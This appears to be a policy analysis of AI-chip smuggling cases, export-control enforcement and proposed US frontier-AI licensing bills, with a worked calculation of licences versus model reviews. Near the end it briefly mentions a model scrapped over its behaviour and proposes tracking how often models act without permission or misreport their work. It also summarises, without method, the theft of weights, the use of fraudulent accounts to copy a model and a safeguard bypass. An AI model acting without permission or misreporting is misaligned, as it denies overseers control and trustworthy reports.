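| Super Micro, US, charged March 2026 | $2.5 billion | Servers sold to a front company in Southeast Asia, then moved to China by brokers | One guilty plea in October 2026; two others charged |
| Head of a California technology company, US, arrested in autumn 2026 | $300 million | Servers sent through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork | Charges only |
| Hao Global, US | 1,776 H100 chips | Diversion to China | Plea deal |
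| Three men in Singapore, charged in 2025 | About $390 million | Suppliers misled about the final user | Fraud charges |

The Super Micro case is the largest. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Servers worth $2.5 billion went to the front company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth reaching China, in April and May 2025, though prosecutors appear to think that at least half of the servers ended up there.

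Many of the warning signs were visible to outsiders. The buyer was reportedly a firm in Bangkok, and Grunewald calculates that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in a country that has only a few hundred. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the defendants allegedly used forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Asking how the buyer will power the machines has a good chance of exposing this kind of deception, which an inspector who only counts boxes can miss.

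FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) argues that there are limits to how well the chip industry can police itself, and the Megaspeed case supports this. A seller has a financial reason to be lenient when it checks its best customers, and Megaspeed was an official Nvidia Cloud Partner and one of Nvidia's biggest customers in the region. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them later said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

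As *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes it, the October arrest followed the same pattern. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) finds the same three steps in four US prosecutions: a front company places the order, the customer named on the documents never receives the goods, and a middleman in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. One of the front companies was an estate agency in Tampa. The suppliers sold the chips legally, so regulators who checked only the first sale would have found nothing wrong.

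### Who checks abroad

BIS can visit a foreign buyer, either before licensing an export or after delivery, to see whether the buyer is genuine and still has the goods. BIS reports that it made 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and that export control officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of them. There were only 11 of these officers in 2025 (congress.wiki), so they averaged nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week.

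The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS used such checks to stop goods reaching Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 of 676 checks favourable and 38 unfavourable. The other 94 were "unverified", which usually means that the officer couldn't get in, couldn't find the company or couldn't establish where the goods were. About one in five checks therefore did not receive a favourable rating.

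The auditors were more worried about how BIS chose what to check. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, and a senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at sales from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most of those interviewed didn't know about the agency's targeting guidelines or didn't use them. After the checks, BIS was supposed to put every unverified company on a watch list, but it left out 15 of the 94, added 19 only after the auditors asked, and took 706 days to add one company.

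The audit also reports that BIS checks less than 1% of exported items. BIS reasonably objects that most US exports, such as farm goods, are outside its authority or pose no security risk. It also cites the one-in-five result as proof that the checks work, but that result shows only that officers find problems where they look, not how many they would find elsewhere. The auditors concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

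The agency has asked Congress for money to station 40 more officers abroad and hire nearly 290 more enforcement agents, according to Mondaq. The additional officers would more than quadruple its overseas staff. More staff would help less, though, if the specialists who choose which warehouses to inspect kept working from spreadsheets.

### Blanket or specific licences

There is not enough public evidence to tell whether blanket export permissions lead to more diversion than approvals of individual sales. Intuitively they would, because no official looks at each sale. The answer would help a government choose between company licences and model approvals.

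Governments give trusted companies blanket licences to ship to friendly countries and require specific licences, reviewed case by case, for riskier trade. A lower diversion rate under blanket licences therefore doesn't show that they prevent diversion better. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that buyers divert 1% of goods under blanket licences and 4% under specific licences. If buyers would have diverted 10% of the risky goods without any review, the specific licences prevented more than half of that diversion, and moving the risky trade to blanket licences would greatly increase diversion.

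Fewer than a third of the checks on defence exports that the State Department closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. Most American arms exports need specific licences, which officials review case by case. The share of unfavourable checks doesn't show how often that review fails, because officials choose the suspicious cases to check, and an unfavourable result can mean something less serious than diversion.

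Every comparison of diversion under the two kinds of licence leaves out undetected cases, and the share that goes undetected probably differs between them. A company with a blanket licence keeps most of the records itself, while a specific licence gives the government a file that investigators can start from. More recorded diversion under specific licences could therefore mean only that officials find more of it.

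Much of the chip smuggling used no licence of either kind. The front companies bought hardware in countries where the sale needed no permission, or lied to make it seem that none was needed. The chip record is therefore mainly evidence of what happens when a government relies on sellers to notice bad buyers. The validated end-user programme might have been a better test of blanket permission, but its on-site checks were weak in the early years, so a clean record there is weak evidence that such permission works.

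The November rule moved sales to companies in five countries from no licence to case-by-case licences on a known date, so researchers can compare trade before and after as a rough experiment. They would also have to watch neighbouring countries, since smugglers who can no longer use Malaysia may move to Vietnam. A better test would be for officials to make random checks on similar buyers under both kinds of licence. Nothing in the published figures suggests that BIS does this, and with 11 officers abroad it would struggle to.

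### The same routes with AI models

A model whose weights anyone may download cannot be diverted, because everyone already has permission. Other models can be diverted in four main ways, and licensing the company would prevent some of these much better than reviewing the model.

**Stolen weights** are the closest equivalent of a smuggled chip, but worse, because a thief who copies them once can run as many copies of the model as the available hardware allows. The developer still has the original and may not notice the theft. A company licence is the right tool because it can require the developer to limit access to the weights, log what is copied and vet staff. A model review would do very little beyond establishing how strong the protection needs to be.

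In the best documented recent case, a federal jury in San Francisco in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems, rather than model weights, while building ties with Chinese companies. Google could have caught him sooner under the kind of security rules a licence might impose, but it presumably had many such rules already, so a licence would reduce the risk from insiders without eliminating it.

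The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework had put the weights of certain advanced models on the export control list, and the November 2026 rule removed that category. Theft is still a crime, but a regulator who wanted a rule on sending closed weights abroad would have to write a new one.

**Resold or falsely obtained accounts** let a customer misrepresent its identity, as a false end user does, and use the technology remotely, as with a rented data centre. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, partly through services that resell access. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with these labs and has lobbied for tighter controls on China, but it is the only party with the logs.

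Those numbers average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so someone checking accounts one by one might see nothing odd. Detecting the fraud requires comparing accounts for shared payment details or thousands of similar requests, which only the developer can do. A company licence could require such monitoring, along with identity checks and similar duties for resellers, much as the old American distribution licence made foreign distributors run their own controls. A review of Claude before release would have missed the problem, because the model did what its customers asked. A deployment approval limited to named customers would have made the fraud harder, but it would also have shut out most honest users.

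According to Anthropic, the purpose of those accounts was **copying a model by training on its outputs**. Even a genuine user breaks the terms by doing this. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but it can gain much of the original's ability without any of its safeguards. Monitoring under a company licence could slow this down but probably couldn't stop it, because each answer is harmless by itself and a patient copier can spread the requests more thinly. A model review could help before release by checking how much of its reasoning the model displays, since detailed reasoning is especially useful for training an imitator. Neither the licence nor the review would reach the copier, who is often in another country.

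Developers of hosted models can monitor their customers more easily than chip sellers can. Nvidia had to send people to warehouses to find out where Megaspeed's servers were, whereas the developer of a hosted model sees every request and can cut off a customer within minutes of recognising the misuse. This is an advantage for a regime that trusts the company, but only if the company is willing to look, and a large paying customer is as awkward for an AI developer to investigate as it was for Nvidia.

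**Bypassed safeguards** let a permitted user pursue a forbidden purpose. The case for model review is strongest here, because testers can attack the safeguards before the public does and estimate the damage if they fail. But testers won't find every weakness, as the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards showed in June 2026. A company licence wouldn't have prevented that bypass either, but it could have required the developer to watch for new ones, report the serious ones and fix them by a deadline. Officials could then have enforced those requirements in June instead of resorting to an order that took the model away from everyone.

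## Designs that combine a company licence with model reviews

A company licence and a model review guard against different failures, so a legislature can use both. Several federal proposals from 2026 put duties on the company and provide for some check on its models. The European Union already does this, but it doesn't require permission to operate as a developer or to release a model. The proposals differ mainly in whom they cover, what the reviewer examines, who may block a release and what happens when the reviewer is late.

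### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that its main duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers would have had to publish a safety framework, and they could have been fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements. Private verifiers would have checked the companies, and according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it to the government. Sexton pointed out that the draft would not have required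 anyone to decide before a release whether to block it.

The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought this ban made it harmful on balance.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill in July that deals only with frontier AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, sorts developers that meet the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations into three tiers. The higher tiers also depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months and including affiliates. Each tier adds to the duties of the ones below it.

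| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; notice of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A safety framework that meets federal minimum standards; registration; a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

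Registration is a condition of operating, as in New York, but the fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

The only real licences in the bill are for verifiers, which are private organizations that can show their independence from the AI industry. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license them. A very large developer would have to hire a verifier, give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and let it examine models used only inside the company. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

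This goes beyond checking whether a company follows its own rules. It is also hard for the verifier, which might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack when nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

The bill requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a verifier that was merely careless would not have to compensate the victims.

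Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That is an advantage when tests go out of date within months. But the developer's duty depends on a market for verifiers that hardly exists. A very large developer would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce first licensed one with room for a client, and if Commerce never did, the duty would never begin.

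Developers don't have to wait for a verifier's report before releasing a model, so a late report would not delay a release. A developer could launch a model the day after one six-month report and have no new assessment until the next. The bill has two provisions that partly cover this gap, though neither holds the model back in the meantime. A verifier must report new abilities that undermine its earlier findings within seven days of learning of them, and the under secretary can order an extra assessment after a substantial modification to a model.

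A developer also has some freedom to reject the verifier's recommendations. After each report, it has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that response is enough. The bill sets a fine for failing to reply but no specific fine for replying and declining the recommendations, although it leaves room for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory.

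The advocacy group ARI thinks the July bill improves on the June draft but objects that it would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Under the bill, any member of the public could confidentially report a serious safety incident, so employees would have some way to report. But the bill doesn't protect them from being fired, whereas the June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

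The July bill's ban on state laws is permanent and would start too early. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. The ban would apply on enactment because the bill sets no later date, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and longer to hire a verifier. For up to a year, California could not enforce its framework rules and no federal rules would have replaced them. Congress could fix this by ending each state duty on the day its federal replacement begins.

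### An emergency brake

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and the bill defines a catastrophic risk in almost the same way as California does.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. He would first have to notify the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless he found in writing that the danger was too close to allow this. The company could request a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within another 30 days. The Secretary would have to show the company the information he relied on and prove his case. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it.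 Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to ten years in prison.

This would have improved on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which came with no published test for lifting it. But until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one. The restriction on Anthropic lasted 18 days. A provisional order of that length could have ended before the company's hearing, without any judge considering whether the evidence justified it.

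The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the restriction was an ordinary export control. A company would reply that the government feared foreign spies only because of what they might do with the model. Congress could settle this in advance by naming export controls in the clause.

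An order restricting a model would also cover fine-tuned and merged versions of it, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would handle some of the hard cases that a permission tied to one set of weights cannot, at least while the developer still controls the copies.

The emergency power is limited as a way of approving models. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped over its behaviour, would probably not have met the standard for using the power. The Secretary would also have to learn of the danger from a verifier, an incident report or his own testers, possibly after the release. ARI's principles are a little broader and call for a defined procedure to prohibit or pause a deployment when a developer violates clear standards, as well as when the public is in serious danger.

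### The Senate talks and a new House outline

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that could go further. It would cover the most capable models, and Reuters names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Developers would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

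The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Without a text, it is unclear what would happen if those experts ran late. A power to block models matters before release only if companies have to wait for a decision.

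The range of risks a law covers could matter as much as the power it grants. Cruz wrote that he was working on biological and nuclear dangers. A law limited to those would not have covered the hacking abilities that alarmed officials in June.

On November 19, House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of another plan (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They still have to turn it into a bill, and details such as deadlines and grounds for refusal usually depend on the drafting.

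### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's plan for a federal framework, published on June 2, 2026, also has two levels. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors every year. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would also have to evaluate the most capable models, with their safeguards, before public release. Thresholds would determine when a later version needed a new evaluation, so that developers could make small improvements without repeating the process.

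CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block anything. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The main practical pressure on developers would come from government purchasing, because the plan would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems on their own devices.

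OpenAI argues that a strong system needs several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Published findings would put some pressure on companies. If CAISI warned that a model could help design a pathogen and the company released it anyway, the company would have trouble justifying the release to customers, insurers and a jury.

In its markup of the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology answers that this is weakest for the worst risks, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. It also objects to automatic permission when CAISI is late, and suggests a limited extension instead. That is a sensible compromise if CAISI gets only one extension and must finish within it.

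Anthropic has supported two quite different approaches. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic proposed a testing system in June like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. He is a critic and the draft was not final, but the contrast is a reason to judge companies' proposals by their legal wording rather than their essays.

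| Proposal | Who is covered | What somebody reviews | Who may block a release | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The company, through private verifiers | Nobody has to decide before release | Releases don't wait |
| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers, with verifiers only for the top one | The company, including its internal use of models | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Releases don't wait, and the duty to hire a verifier starts only after Commerce has licensed one |
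| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Models, with the tester undecided | The government, subject to a court challenge | Not settled |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Large developers, and the most capable models | The company every year, and the model before release | Nobody | The developer may release |

### A licence with limits

A legislature could instead copy the way that governments combine bulk and specific export licences. A bulk licence covers only listed items and destinations, and an AI developer's licence could list abilities and kinds of release in the same way. For instance:

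| Model's tested abilities | Staff use | Vetted customers | Hosted public access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the licence's limits | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Near the limits | Covered | Covered | Covered | Apply |
| Above a limit | Covered, with notice to the regulator | Apply | Apply | Apply |

In cases marked "covered" in the table, the developer runs its own tests, files the results and goes ahead. In cases marked "apply", it must wait for officials to review that model and that kind of release. The regulator would base the limits on how models it had already examined performed, for example how far they got in a simulated network or how much they helped a novice with dangerous biology. Published weights need approval sooner because nobody can recall them.

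Suppose a developer trains a model that breaks into a test network that none of the developer's earlier models could breach, as GPT-6 Astra did. The company may keep using the model internally after telling the regulator, but has to apply for approval before selling access. If it releases a faster version the next month that does no better on any of the tests, the company's existing licence covers that version.

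The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour, so the limits would have to cover more than a model's abilities. They would also need to cover behaviour such as how often it acts without permission or misreports what it did. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. For cases like this, the regulator would need results with the safeguards on and off, and would have to count removing a safeguard as a change even when the weights stay the same.

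The developer would normally decide which row applied, as an exporter classifies its own goods. This is the weakest point of the design, because a company that misjudges a model's danger will probably also misjudge whether it has to apply for a review. Some triggers should therefore be facts that an auditor can check later, such as a new large training run, the publication of weights, access to new tools or the removal of a safeguard. The FRONTIER Act already lists releasing weights and enabling new kinds of fine-tuning as examples of substantial modifications. It requires only a new public report after such changes, so a legislature could achieve much of this design by making the largest developers wait for a review.

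If the licence allowed each model to be slightly better than the last one released, a developer could also make a large improvement in ten small steps without any review. The regulator should instead compare each new model with the last one its own staff examined. After approving a stronger model, it could raise the limit to match, much as export officials can add a country to a licence.

The rule for late decisions could depend on whether a release is reversible. For hosted access, the agency might have 30 days and one extension of 14, after which the developer could offer the model to vetted customers while the review continued. For published weights, a missed deadline should never count as approval, but the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision. Delay would then have some consequences for the agency, but an overloaded office could not approve an irreversible release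 by accident.

A new developer has no reviewed model on which to base its limits, so it would have to apply for approval of its first frontier release, which would put it at a disadvantage to established companies. Basing the limits on any comparable reviewed model, including other developers' models, would reduce that disadvantage, but the newcomer would still have to show that its tests and security were good.

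Under this arrangement, officials could also impose a moderate penalty on a careless developer by lowering its limits or removing public access from its list for new models.

### A worked example

The simple calculation below shows when combining a company licence with model reviews would help. All of its inputs are invented, so the results can't be used to estimate how many dangerous models there are.

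Suppose ten developers together make 120 changes a year, counting new models, updates and new kinds of release. Six of these changes are dangerous, and they are spread evenly across the developers. Without a licence, developers catch 60% of their own dangerous changes. Under a company licence with security rules and audits, nine of the developers catch 85%, but the tenth is careless and catches only 30%.

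The regulator has enough staff to review all 120 changes thinly or 40 of them fully. A thin review catches half of the dangerous changes that firms have missed, and a full review catches 80%. Under the combined design, firms flag 40 changes that go beyond their licences, including three quarters of the dangerous changes.

The expected number of dangerous changes that get through is:

**misses = D × (1 − c) × (1 − f × r)**

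Here D is the number of dangerous changes, c is the share that firms catch themselves, f is the share of the rest that officials review, and r is the share of those reviewed changes that officials catch. If these values differ between firms, the total is the sum of the formula's results for each firm.

With model approval alone, firms miss 2.4 of the six dangerous changes and officials catch half of those, which leaves 1.2. With a company licence alone, the nine careful firms miss 0.81 of their 5.4 dangerous changes and the careless firm misses 0.42 of its 0.6, for a total of 1.23. Under the combined design, reviews catch 60% of that 1.23 (three quarters times 80%), which leaves about 0.49.

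| Design | Missed by firms | Caught by reviewers | Expected misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approval alone | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Company licence alone | 1.23 | 0 | 1.23 |
| Combined | 1.23 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Combined, but the careless firm flags nothing | 1.23 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

A company licence alone and model approval alone perform almost equally because of the numbers chosen for this example. The licence would do better if firms caught more than 80% of their dangerous changes on average, but here they catch 79.5%.

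The combined design beats model approval when

**(1 − c₁) × (1 − f × r₁) < (1 − c₀) × (1 − r₀)**

where c₁ and r₁ are the catch rates of licensed firms and full reviews, and c₀ and r₀ are those of unlicensed firms and thin reviews. If licensing doesn't make firms any more careful, the condition reduces to f × r₁ > r₀. The flagged set would then have to contain more than 62.5% of the dangerous changes that firms miss. If licensing works as well as assumed, 3% would be enough. So the combination can survive either poor flags or a useless licence, but it loses to model approval if both fail.

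The combined design is more sensitive to careless firms than model approval alone. If three of the ten firms were careless and flagged nothing, it would miss 1.51 dangerous changes a year, more than model approval alone would. With two such firms, it would miss 1.13, slightly fewer than model approval alone.

Random checks would reduce that danger. If each firm normally flags four changes a year and one flags none, the regulator should take notice. Suppose it uses the four reviews it has saved to check four of that firm's twelve changes, chosen at random. Expected misses would fall from 0.74 to about 0.63. A cleverer firm would flag four harmless changes to look normal, so the regulator should keep some random checks for every firm.

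### What the calculation leaves out

The formula ignores delay. Model approval delays all 120 changes, 114 of which are harmless. The combined design delays only 40, although each full review might take longer than a thin one. If delays do a lot of harm, the combined design is better than it looks from the number of misses alone.

The formula assumes that reviewers are as likely to catch a danger the firm missed as any other danger. But if firms and officials use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same dangers. Suppose half of the changes that firms miss are undetectable with existing tests. The reviewers' catch rates would halve, and misses would rise to 1.8 under model approval and 0.86 under the combined design. The combined design would still miss fewer, but it would be much less safe than it first appeared. Reviewers can reduce this problem by designing their own tests.

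The same is true of flags. A firm that doesn't notice a danger may not notice that it should apply. If the flagged changes included only a third of the dangers that firms missed, instead of three quarters, the combined design would let through 0.90 a year. That increase is a reason to use triggers that don't depend on the firm's judgement.

Firms might also check their models less carefully because they expect officials to find their mistakes. In this example, adding reviews to a company licence would do more harm than good only if the share of dangerous changes that the nine careful firms catch fell from 85% to below about 51%. That would be a very large drop, but regulators should still fine companies that submit models whose dangers the companies should have found.

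The formula treats every dangerous change as equally harmful. Suppose five of the six changes would each cause one unit of harm, and the sixth, a publication of weights, would cause 100. Under the combined design, the expected harm would be about 8.6 units a year. It would fall to about 4.5 if every publication of weights went to full review, with nothing else changed. A regulator with few experts should therefore assign them first to releases that nobody can reverse.
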